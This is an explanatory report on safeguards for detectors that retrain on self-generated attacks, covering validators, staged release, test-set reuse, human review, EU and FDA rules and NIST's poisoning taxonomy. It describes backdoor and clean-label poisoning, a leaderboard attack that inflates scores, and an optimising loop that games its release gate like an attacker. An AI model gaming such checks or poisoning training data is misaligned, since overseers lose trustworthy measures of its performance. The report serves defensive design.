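No public report seems to describe a production detector that generates its own attacks, retrains on them and releases the result without human approval. Google's phishing classifier came closest, but it didn't generate attacks. Such systems may still exist unreported, because security companies have good reasons not to publish how their detectors update.

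### An automatic check that passed a faulty update

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 involved no learning, but it shows what can happen when an automatic check approves a bad update to a detector. CrowdStrike regularly sends new detection rules to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July, one of these updates crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

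CrowdStrike's root-cause report of August 2024 traces the crash to a mismatch between a new type of rule, which had 21 input fields, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. One of the rules in the July update required it, and when the software tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer.

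An automatic validator had passed the rule because the validator was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values. Earlier rules of the new type had worked for months without trouble, so the company had no warning.

CrowdStrike released the update without first sending it to a small group of computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. The company then corrected the validator, added a check on the number of inputs and began releasing this kind of update in stages.

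## Safeguards that work without a human reading each update

CrowdStrike's validator passed a faulty rule because it was built on the same wrong assumption as the rule. An automatic check can replace a reviewer only if it adds information the detector lacks, such as a trusted label, a record of where an example came from, or the output of a model with different weaknesses. Researchers have studied reusable test sets and abstention in depth, but the case for silent running, staged release and rollback is based more on arithmetic and engineering practice than on experiments with self-training detectors.

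### Label checks that do not rely on the detector

The most reliable way to check a self-generated label is with a test that doesn't involve the detector. For example, a company can run a generated malware file in a sandbox, an isolated computer, to confirm that the file still does damage. Language models that set their own Python problems learned with a check of this kind and collapsed without one.

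Such a gate is most useful when the loop trains only on examples where the detector's output differs from the label. In the earlier calculation, a generator wrote 1,000 texts, 50 of them mislabelled, and the output of a detector with 98% accuracy differed from the label for 19 correctly labelled texts and 49 mislabelled ones. If a gate removes 90% of the mislabelled texts and keeps 95% of the others, about 18 correctly labelled texts and 5 mislabelled ones remain, and the share of wrong labels falls from 72% to 21%.

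That assumes the gate's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. The 19 correctly labelled texts include attacks that the detector missed, and a gate with similar weaknesses will tend to reject those as harmless. If the gate keeps only half of the 19, 34% of the remaining labels are wrong, and the detector loses many of the attacks it most needs for training.

An outsider may also tamper with the data or the gate. Yu and colleagues propose recording the origin of everything that enters training and blocking any source that behaves abnormally. They also propose having the evaluator rescore random examples and withholding the batch if the scores differ too much. They have not tested either proposal. Rescoring would detect an evaluator whose answers had changed, but not one that had always made the same mistake.

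### Disagreement between judges

When no program can determine the correct label, the loop can use two models to label each example and train only on the examples where they agree. Suppose the label is either "phishing" or "harmless" and each model is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18% of examples and are both wrong on 1%. About 1.2% of the labels in the remaining 82% are therefore wrong.

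If half of each judge's mistakes are on examples that fool both, the judges disagree on only 10% of examples and are both wrong on 5%. About 5.6% of the labels the filter keeps are then wrong, so it removes less than half of the error. Falling disagreement can mean either that the labels are improving or that the generator has found examples that fool both judges.

Settling disagreements by majority vote discards a useful warning. DroidEvolver, for example, retrained whichever of its models disagreed with the rest. Yu and colleagues point out that majority voting can reinforce answers that are consistent but wrong. Leaving disputed examples out of training avoids this but also leaves out many new attacks, so these examples are good candidates for the few labels that people can provide.

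### Anchor data and old attacks

Anchor data protect against self-induced drift and collapse, but their share of the training set shrinks unless the training loop maintains it. A phishing filter might start with 10,000 trusted emails and add 5,000 generated ones a week. After 18 weeks, the trusted emails make up a tenth of the training set. To keep their share at 20%, the training program would have to give each trusted email 2.25 times the weight of a generated one.

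Even when anchor data makes up a fixed share of the training set, it can include too few examples of some kinds of harmless message. If the training set contains two trusted newsletters and 50 that the filter has wrongly labelled phishing, the filter will probably learn to treat newsletters as phishing, however much anchor data it has for other kinds of message. The anchor data should therefore include enough examples of each kind of harmless message that the filter must not block.

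The best evidence for keeping anchor data comes from the malware replay in which ADAPT, without its original labelled files, ended up performing worse than a detector that never updated. Minnei and colleagues kept all past data in their tests, but suggest that a system running for many years could train on a sliding window of recent samples. This would limit the computation needed for retraining and stop old samples from dominating. A plain sliding window would eventually discard the anchor data, so the anchor data must be exempt.

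Replaying old attacks prevents forgetting and the cycling that can follow from it. The Go program that trained through nine rounds of attack and defence kept beating its earlier opponents, though it still lost to new ones. Yu and colleagues note that old examples can become too easy to teach the model anything, and suggest dropping those it has mastered. Dropping them is risky for a detector, because attackers may return to an old method once the detector has forgotten it. An operator who drops an attack from training can still keep it in the release test.

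### More than one generator

Using several generators reduces the risk that the detector learns only the patterns in one generator's attacks. If each of three generators has a 30% chance of failing to produce a certain kind of attack, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. If they all fail on the same kinds of attack, that chance remains 30%.

Some evidence suggests that different language models vary in what they write. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, each model's invented requests covered a markedly different range of subjects, but the experiment did not measure how well the requests evaded a detector. OpenAI's many-defender result is more relevant because some attacks tailored to one model failed on others.

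In the Go experiments, programs with different designs apparently learned the same weakness through self-play. Three phishing generators with different designs could likewise share a weakness if they were trained on the same collection of emails. Keeping one generator's attacks out of the detector's training and using them only in the release test would show how well the detector handles attacks from an unfamiliar source.

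### Limits on each update

Limiting how much the model can change in one retraining round reduces the damage from a bad batch. The long-term effect depends on which version of the model the loop measures that change against.

Suppose a detector's threshold should stay at 5, but wrong labels pull it towards 4, and a penalty on change lets it move only half the way each week. If the program measures change from the previous week's version, the threshold moves to 4.5, 4.25, 4.125 and, after ten weeks, 4.001, so the penalty only delays the error. If the program always measures change from the original version, the threshold stays at 4.5. It would also stay there if attackers had changed their methods and 4 were now the right value, so a fixed reference limits useful adaptation by the same amount.

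Han and colleagues designed their filter to pull the model back towards a trusted reference each round. Their abstract promises convergence with samples of constant size, but the proof assumes that the random error added each round shrinks to zero, which they justify by letting the samples grow. Pulling back helps even without that assumption. If each round adds random error with variance $\sigma^2$ and the pull halves the distance to the reference, the variance settles at

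$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^2}\approx 1.33\,\sigma^2$$

Without the pull, it would reach $100\,\sigma^2$ after 100 rounds.

For language models, the usual way to limit change is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model. An operator can also count how many verdicts change on a fixed set of inputs. Neither measure shows which kinds of input are affected. A limit of 1% on a set of 100,000 emails permits 1,000 changed verdicts, which could include the verdicts on every email from one bank.

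### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A detector that cannot abstain has to label even inputs unlike anything in its training data. If it can abstain, the retraining loop can keep those inputs out of training and set them aside to be handled separately.

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed a method called Transcendent that decides when a malware detector should abstain. It uses tools from conformal prediction, a statistical theory that compares each new example with earlier ones. The program first needs a measure of how unusual an example is. For a detector made of many decision trees, this can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict. The program then compares the new file with known files of the class that the detector has assigned to it:

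$$p=\frac{\text{known files at least as unusual as the new one}}{\text{all known files in the comparison}}$$

Suppose the detector classifies an app as harmless, but only 12 of 1,000 known harmless apps are at least as unusual as this one. Then $p$ is 0.012. If the threshold for "harmless" is 0.05, the system rejects the classification and quarantines the app. Each class has its own threshold, which a search program sets using labelled files.

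The team trained a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years, without retraining. When the detector had to classify every app, its performance deteriorated severely within a year. When it could abstain on some apps, its F1 score on the rest stayed above 0.8 for two years. Abstention raised the four-year average F1 score from 0.44 to 0.76 in the fastest version, and from 0.48 to 0.95 in a version that took a vote among ten separately calibrated checks.

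The detector's own probabilities were a poor substitute. Using them to decide when to abstain raised the average only from 0.46 to 0.53 in the voting version and lowered it slightly in the fast one. This matters for any loop that accepts its own labels whenever the detector is confident, because a detector can be confidently wrong about a new kind of malware.

In the fast version, the detector would have caught none of the malware among the apps it rejected, so quarantining them prevented misses. But the high scores cover only the apps it accepted, and someone still has to deal with the rejected ones. Rejections averaged about 26 a day and rose over the years. That average is manageable, since Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day.

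A system without analysts could apply a milder measure to uncertain cases. For example, the team suggests that a website ask the owner of a possibly fake account to solve a simple puzzle, and demand proof of identity only when the detector's verdict is reliable. A rising rejection rate can also trigger retraining or another response before errors accumulate.

The comparison data must be representative. DroidEvolver used a similar measure but compared each app with a small, fixed-size collection of earlier apps. In a two-year test by Barbero and colleagues, DroidEvolver rejected more correct verdicts than it kept, which may have contributed to its self-poisoning in the last four months.

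Conformal prediction normally guarantees a certain error rate only if old and new examples come from the same source in no particular order. Attackers break that condition, so Transcendent uses the $p$-values as a warning and cannot guarantee an error rate. Malware that closely imitates a familiar harmless app could still pass. A loop that trains only on inputs that look familiar will learn little about new attacks unless labels for the quarantined files come from somewhere else.

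### How large a release test has to be

Before release, a gate can run the new version on harmless files with trusted labels and count the false alarms. At a normal false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 files should produce an average of 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.2 from chance alone. A common rule allows three standard deviations above the expected count, so it rejects a version that raises 20 or more false alarms. With 100,000 files, the expected count is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the limit is 130.

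| True false positive rate of the new version | Chance of rejection with 10,000 files | Chance of rejection with 100,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (no change) | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.12% | 2% | 19% |
| 0.15% | 12% | 96% |
| 0.20% | 53% | over 99.9% |

The smaller test detects a doubling of false alarms only about half the time. The larger one almost always detects a doubling but misses most 20% increases.

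Comparing the old and new versions file by file makes better use of the same data than counting total false alarms. Suppose the old version flags 10 harmless files, and the new one flags those 10 and 10 more. If the update were equally likely to add a false alarm or remove one, all ten changes would be additions only once in 1,024 trials. This is strong evidence that the new version is worse, while the total of 20 alarms alone is a borderline result.

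The comparison must also use a fixed baseline. Suppose the gate accepts any version with at most 5% more false alarms than the one before. An increase of 5% a week passes every time, and after 52 weeks the rate is

$$1.05^{52}\approx 12.6$$

times its original value. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have become 1.26%. With a fixed limit of 130 alarms on 100,000 files, the gate would probably stop this by the seventh week, when the expected count is about 141.

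Averages can hide a failure that affects one group. Suppose the 100,000 files consist of 100 groups of 1,000, and the false positive rate for one group rises from 0.1% to 3%. The expected total number of false positives rises only from 100 to 129, so the overall gate misses the problem about half the time, but that group's count rises from about 1 to about 30.

Checking 100 groups also creates 100 chances of a false rejection. With a limit of six alarms per group, the gate would reject about 6% of good versions. Raising the limit to eight reduces this to about 0.1%, and the gate would still catch a jump to 30. Checking each group is worthwhile because an average can hide a decline, as it did when the hallucination detector's average score rose while its score on RAGTruth fell.

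If the gate counted only false alarms, it would pass a version that flags nothing. To measure missed attacks, it also needs a second test set made up of labelled attacks, including old ones and some from a generator not used in training.

### Why a test set wears out

The calculations above assume that the new version is independent of the test files. This is true at the first release, but later versions may depend on earlier test results. The test set can then lose its value even if no test file ever enters training.

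Choosing the candidate with the best test score is enough to make a detector look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions of a detector each catch 90% of attacks in reality, and each is tested on the same 1,000 attacks. Chance moves each result by about one percentage point. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best result will average about 91.8%, even though that version is no better than the others. The overestimate is smaller if the versions make similar mistakes.

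Repeated use of a test set can make a classifier look much more accurate than it is. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. Their program looked for features that happened to match the labels in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier's accuracy was over 63% on the test set, because the program had picked up accidental patterns there, but 50% on fresh data.

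*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an even simpler attack on public competitions where entrants submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores. The attacker submits random sets of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels, the kept sets are right about 50.6% of the time on average. After 500 submissions, the attacker has kept about 250 sets, and their majority vote is right on about 58% of the hidden labels but still only 50% of any other data. A loop that tries many updates and keeps the ones with better scores can inflate its score in a similar way by accident.

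### Making a test set last longer

The simplest remedy is to reveal less. If the gate returns only "pass" or "fail", the loop gets at most one bit per release. Dwork and colleagues proved a general bound: if the gate's earlier results could have formed $N$ different sequences, and the test would misjudge any one fixed version with probability $\beta$, the chance of a misjudgement after all those results is at most $N\beta$.

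Suppose a loop releases weekly, receives only "pass" or "fail" from each check, and must get a new test set after a fourth rejection. Before the 52nd check, there are 22,152 possible sequences of results with no more than three rejections. With 100,000 files and a limit of 130 alarms, a version fixed in advance with a doubled false positive rate passes about once in 20 million trials. The chance that such a version passes the 52nd check is therefore at most about 0.1%, however the loop has used the earlier results. Adding the weekly bounds gives about 1.5% for the whole year.

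Without the cap on rejections, 51 answers could form over two quadrillion histories, and the limit would be useless. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents that modify themselves. Its method, REUSE, reveals only whether a change has passed and divides an allowance for errors among all possible histories of decisions.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a method, Thresholdout, for developers who need a score. A program compares the model's scores on the training data and the test data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test score with some random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, it stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false gain. In a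 second experiment, where 20 features really were related to the labels, the method still led to a good classifier. Both experiments used looser settings than the proof requires.

Thresholdout would suit a self-labelling detector less well. Its guarantee holds for any training set, but its budget lasts only if training and test scores usually agree. A detector that labels its own training data will often score much higher on that data than on trusted labels, and would then use up the budget quickly.

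The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can create grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's guaranteed limit on this error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase multiplies the limit by only about 1.26. The Ladder's scores stayed within the range expected from chance even against an attack adapted to it.

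A detector's operators could use the Ladder to choose among candidate improvements. It would not work as a safety monitor, because it repeats the old best score when a new version is worse. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also finds that the amount of test data needed for the Ladder's guarantee grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts sharing the test. Several loops sharing one test set would have the same problem.

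Reporting detailed results can require an even larger test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when users can ask for the best score under any weighting of several criteria, the required test size can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. A gate that checks 100 groups should therefore return a single overall result to the loop instead of all 100 results.

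Reusing a test set often does less harm in practice than these worst cases suggest. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public test sets. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes another study in which models scored lower on newly collected test sets, but improvements on the old sets mostly carried over. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from one competition, the rankings barely changed, partly because there had been little overfitting to correct.

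Those results mostly concern people trying to build good models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* also reports simple attacks that misled real language-model benchmarks. A program rewarded for passing a gate may behave more like an attacker than an honest competitor, so the earlier results are less reassuring for a self-training loop.

These methods don't stop a test set from going out of date. Their guarantees apply only to new examples of the same kind as the test data, but phishing and malware change. An operator therefore needs two test sets: a fixed one to reveal drift caused by the detector's own retraining, and one of recently labelled examples to measure performance on current attacks. Near-copies, such as emails from one phishing campaign, must all go in either the training data or the test data, because splitting them between the two would make the test measure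 little more than memorization.

### Silent running, staged release and rollback

A new version can run beside the old one, with both classifying the same live messages but only the old version's verdicts taking effect. This reveals crashes, slow responses and sudden changes in the number of alarms before anyone loses an email. A large new phishing campaign usually changes the number of alarms from both versions, while a fault in the update changes only the new version's.

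Silent running compares the two versions without labels, so it cannot show which is right when they disagree. If the old version flags 2,000 messages a day and the new one flags 5,000, the extra 3,000 may be newly detected attacks or false alarms. Attackers also respond only to verdicts that take effect, so the silent test shows how the new version handles attacks aimed at the old one. The theory of performative prediction describes this difficulty.

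A staged release applies the new version to a small share of users first. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

Staging works best for faults that show up quickly. Suppose the first group receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, and people complain about one in twenty of those blocked. The company would expect 10 complaints in 20 days, or 20 if the new version doubled the false positive rate. As in the small release test, which has the same expected counts, a limit of 20 complaints would catch the doubling only about half the time, after almost three weeks. A short stage would also miss self-poisoning that develops over months.

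Automatic rollback restores an earlier version of the detector when a measurement crosses a limit. The system also has to restore the earlier training set, or at least remove everything the faulty version labelled or admitted, because that version may already have labelled thousands of examples for the next round. This requires a record of which version handled each example.

Rollback also requires an earlier version that still works well. If the detector has degraded slowly, last week's version may be almost as bad as this week's, and a much older one may miss current attacks. An attacker who knows how to trigger a rollback could force the system to restore a version with a known weakness. The system should therefore test the old version on recent attacks before restoring it, and stop retraining until the cause of the rollback is known.

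### The least that people can usefully check

All these safeguards depend on trusted labels somewhere, and the supply needs renewing as attacks change. A small random sample of the loop's own labels is the cheapest way to obtain independent information about it. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random examples is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

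$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.99\%$$

If people review 300 random examples and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong. At 30 seconds per example, the review takes two and a half hours. If they find one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples with no errors.

The sample must be drawn at random from the labels about to enter training. An error rate of 1% may be less reassuring than it sounds, because it allows 500 wrong labels in a batch of 50,000 examples, and all of them could concern the same bank's newsletter.

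Random sampling is a poor way to find missed attacks. If one in 10,000 messages labelled harmless is really phishing, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of containing one. Reviewers can find more errors per hour by examining messages on which the versions or judges disagree, and those that the detector would have rejected as unfamiliar. The random sample is still necessary because this selection doesn't measure the overall error rate. The malware replays also showed how much the choice of files to label matters.

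### When the reviewers make mistakes

The calculation above assumes that reviewers notice every wrong label. In the Q-FAKER tests, four people judging unaltered texts from one dataset were right only 84% of the time.

People are also more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer checking a detector that is usually right is also looking for something rare. If reviewers miss 30% of wrong labels, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that fewer than about 1.4% of labels are wrong.

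Reviewers may also defer to the machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A reviewer who sees "phishing, 99% confident" before opening an email faces the same temptation to defer, although reading emails differs from reading scans.

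Busy reviewers can come to treat a review as a formality, and an optional review may not happen, as in most runs of StackOne's process. A company that sends every uncertain case to its analysts may also overwhelm them when a new attack appears, because the detector abstains most often then.

Operators can measure some of these weaknesses and partly avoid them. Reviewers can label each example before they see the detector's verdict, so they can't defer to it. The operator can also plant examples with wrong labels to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, then correct the results for it. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated miss rate is 30%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

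## What laws and official guidance ask of systems that keep learning

Whether a company must run any of these checks depends on what its detector is for. The European Union and the US Food and Drug Administration both have rules for AI systems that change after sale, and both let a company have its update procedure assessed once instead of seeking approval for every update. Many security detectors fall outside both sets of rules.

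### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products that already need a safety assessment, and systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and policing.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page contains the rule that comes closest to addressing self-poisoning. Under paragraph 4, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after sale must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also mitigate any such feedback loops that remain. A filter creates this kind of loop when it flags a genuine newsletter as phishing and then trains on that label.

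The rule sets no limit on how many wrong labels may enter training, and it mentions only "possibly biased" outputs. The same paragraph also requires resilience to errors in general. That would probably cover a detector that misses a new malware family and then trains on it as harmless, even if a company argued that the detector had made an error but wasn't biased.

Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders and requires measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and difficulties in applying them.

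### Human oversight and changes fixed in advance

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, as the radiologists did. But it doesn't require anyone to read the training examples or approve each retrained version, so a detector that retrains without human review could comply if someone can override its verdicts.

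Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning doesn't count as substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

This exception is awkward to apply to self-adversarial training. The provider can specify the procedure in advance but not the resulting changes, since the loop is supposed to find attacks that nobody has listed. The documentation would probably have to define the permitted changes by limits, such as a maximum false positive rate.

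For most of the listed sensitive uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that designed the retraining loop would be the only one to judge its update procedure before sale.

### Later dates for the high-risk duties

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI systems in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

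The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. When a detector retrains every week, it is hard to decide when many small changes add up to a significant one.

### Detectors outside the high-risk class

A detector's class depends mainly on its intended use, so the same software can be high-risk for one customer and not for another. The table classifies some typical detectors under the Act as adopted in 2024.

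| Detector and use | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Phishing filter for company email | Not high-risk, because no category covers it |
| Malware scanner protecting a water company's computers | Not high-risk if its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Detector of payment fraud | Not high-risk, because the credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection |
| Forged-image detector that police use to assess evidence | High-risk |
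| Detector of machine-written text that a university uses to catch cheating in exams | Probably high-risk |

The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, as high-risk. Under Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. The water company's malware scanner therefore isn't high-risk, although a system that monitors water pressure on the same network can be. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the law.

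Many self-updating security detectors may therefore fall outside the Act's requirements to control feedback loops, provide human oversight and document retraining in advance. Other laws may still apply, such as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products.

General-purpose models come under separate rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones to carry out and document adversarial testing. This requirement is more relevant to OpenAI's work with GPT-Red than to a small phishing filter, but it doesn't prescribe how to retrain a model on the attacks that testing finds.

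### The FDA's change control plans

Manufacturers normally need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, a law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the three parts of a plan for an AI device should contain. The current edition, from August 2025, keeps the same structure.

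The first part describes the changes. The 2024 edition recommends limiting these to a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also recommends stating how often they will happen and whether every device will get the same update.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. Under the protocol, the manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent previous version. If a version fails and the manufacturer can't trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change.

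The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device can become unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

### How the FDA treats automatic updates

The FDA calls a change automatic if software implements it without human input, review or decision. A loop in which a person approves each release therefore counts as manual, even if every earlier step is automatic. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August 2025 edition of the guidance still requires the plan to state which kind of change it covers.

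The 2024 edition allows plans for automatic changes but does not guarantee that the agency will authorise them. It notes their additional complexity, suggests "guardrails" to limit how far an automatic update can go, and recommends that manufacturers discuss such plans with the agency first.

There is little experience with change control plans so far. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported when the 2024 edition came out that the AI devices then on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change. Most manufacturers of AI devices were not using change control plans between 2023 and 2025, according to the research letter covered in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The plans are a reasonable model for governing a self-retraining detector, but there is little evidence yet of how well they would control one.

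### What a plan for a phishing filter would contain

The FDA has no authority over email filters, but its questions are easy to apply to them. The table outlines a plan for a filter that retrains weekly on emails it has generated and labelled.

| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Changes | Software retrains the model's parameters every week and sends the same update to all customers. The filter still only sorts email into phishing and harmless. |
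| Guardrails | Retraining stops if verdicts on a fixed set of emails change by more than a stated amount. |
| Data | The system records the origin of every example, keeps a minimum share of anchor data and blocks unauthorised additions. |
| Labels | The plan names the gate that checks each label, its measured error rate and its overlap with the filter's own mistakes. |
| Testing | Sealed test sets, with limits on false alarms and missed attacks, overall and for important groups of senders. |
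| Release | A staged release, notice to customers, monitoring of complaints and conditions for rollback. |
| Impact assessment | The expected harm from blocked mail and missed phishing, including the combined effect of a year of updates. |

The entry on labels would be the hardest to write. The FDA asks whether any method for determining the correct answers is automatic, and whether that method's errors are independent of the AI model's errors or tend to coincide with them. Independence would have been hard to show for Google's phishing classifier, which relied on its own blacklist for both training and testing.

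One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows how to set a pass mark for a retrained device. The manufacturer of a hospital monitor wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. To pass, the manufacturer must show that the retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, is no more than a fixed margin below the original's. This is called a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the original phishing filter catches 90% of attacks and the plan allows a loss of up to two percentage points. The new version catches 90% of $n$ test attacks. The lower end of the estimate, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit, is approximately

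$$0.90-1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{n}}$$

With 500 attacks, this gives 87.8%, so the version fails although it scored exactly as well as the original. With 1,000 attacks, it gives 88.4% and the version passes. Chance also affects the score, so a version that is truly as good as the original would pass about two times in three with 1,000 attacks, and almost always with 5,000. If the gate instead rejected a version only when there was clear evidence of harm, a smaller test would make it more lenient.

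The FDA's examples also show which changes a plan does not cover. If the retrained monitor can predict emergencies before they begin, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise that ability, because the plan contained no test for it. In another example, a manufacturer planning to retrain software that recommends ventilator settings needs a new submission because it has to use a different source of correct answers from the one in its plan. For a phishing filter, replacing the language model that judges the labels would be a comparable change.

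### NIST's catalogue of attacks

A plan also has to anticipate attacks on the retraining itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes several kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning makes a model worse overall. Targeted poisoning changes its answers on a few chosen inputs, such as emails from one criminal's address. Backdoor poisoning makes it misbehave whenever an input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase in an email signature. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters.

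A release test that uses a large random set of emails can reveal a general decline in performance, but it will probably miss a backdoor because none of the emails is likely to contain the trigger.

The taxonomy also covers clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels. This restriction offers less protection when the detector labels its own training data, because an attacker who can predict how it will label a file can get the label they want by choosing which file to submit.

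Vassilev's team notes that adversarial training with stronger attacks produces a more robust model, but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs and requires much more computation. Because their taxonomy deals with deliberate attacks, it offers less guidance on a detector that accidentally poisons its own training data.

### Approving updates, approving procedures and monitoring

A reviewer who approves each update can react to something nobody foresaw, such as a sudden change in which senders the filter blocks. But Google's classifier would have needed an approval every day, and the approver usually sees test results, not the training data. Those results can hide a decline, as the hallucination detector's average score did. A reviewer who judges each update separately can also approve a long series of small declines.

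Approving the procedure in advance suits a fast loop much better. Reviewers can spend weeks on where the labels come from, which they could not do for every release. However, problems that the plan's designers failed to imagine still go unchecked. For example, a fixed plan would have let the hallucination generator keep writing evasive answers until someone amended the plan. Under an FDA plan, the manufacturer also documents each permitted change in its own records without submitting it for review, so the agency may not learn promptly that a plan was misapplied.

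Monitoring a system after release can show how real attackers respond, which no earlier test can fully do. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, and the FDA expects the same of manufacturers. Both combine this monitoring with a procedure fixed in advance. But monitoring finds a fault only after it has affected someone, and complaints reveal few missed attacks. In the longest malware replay, ADAPT's false alarms rose most after four years, so its operator would still have needed fresh, trusted labels in the fifth year to measure the problem.
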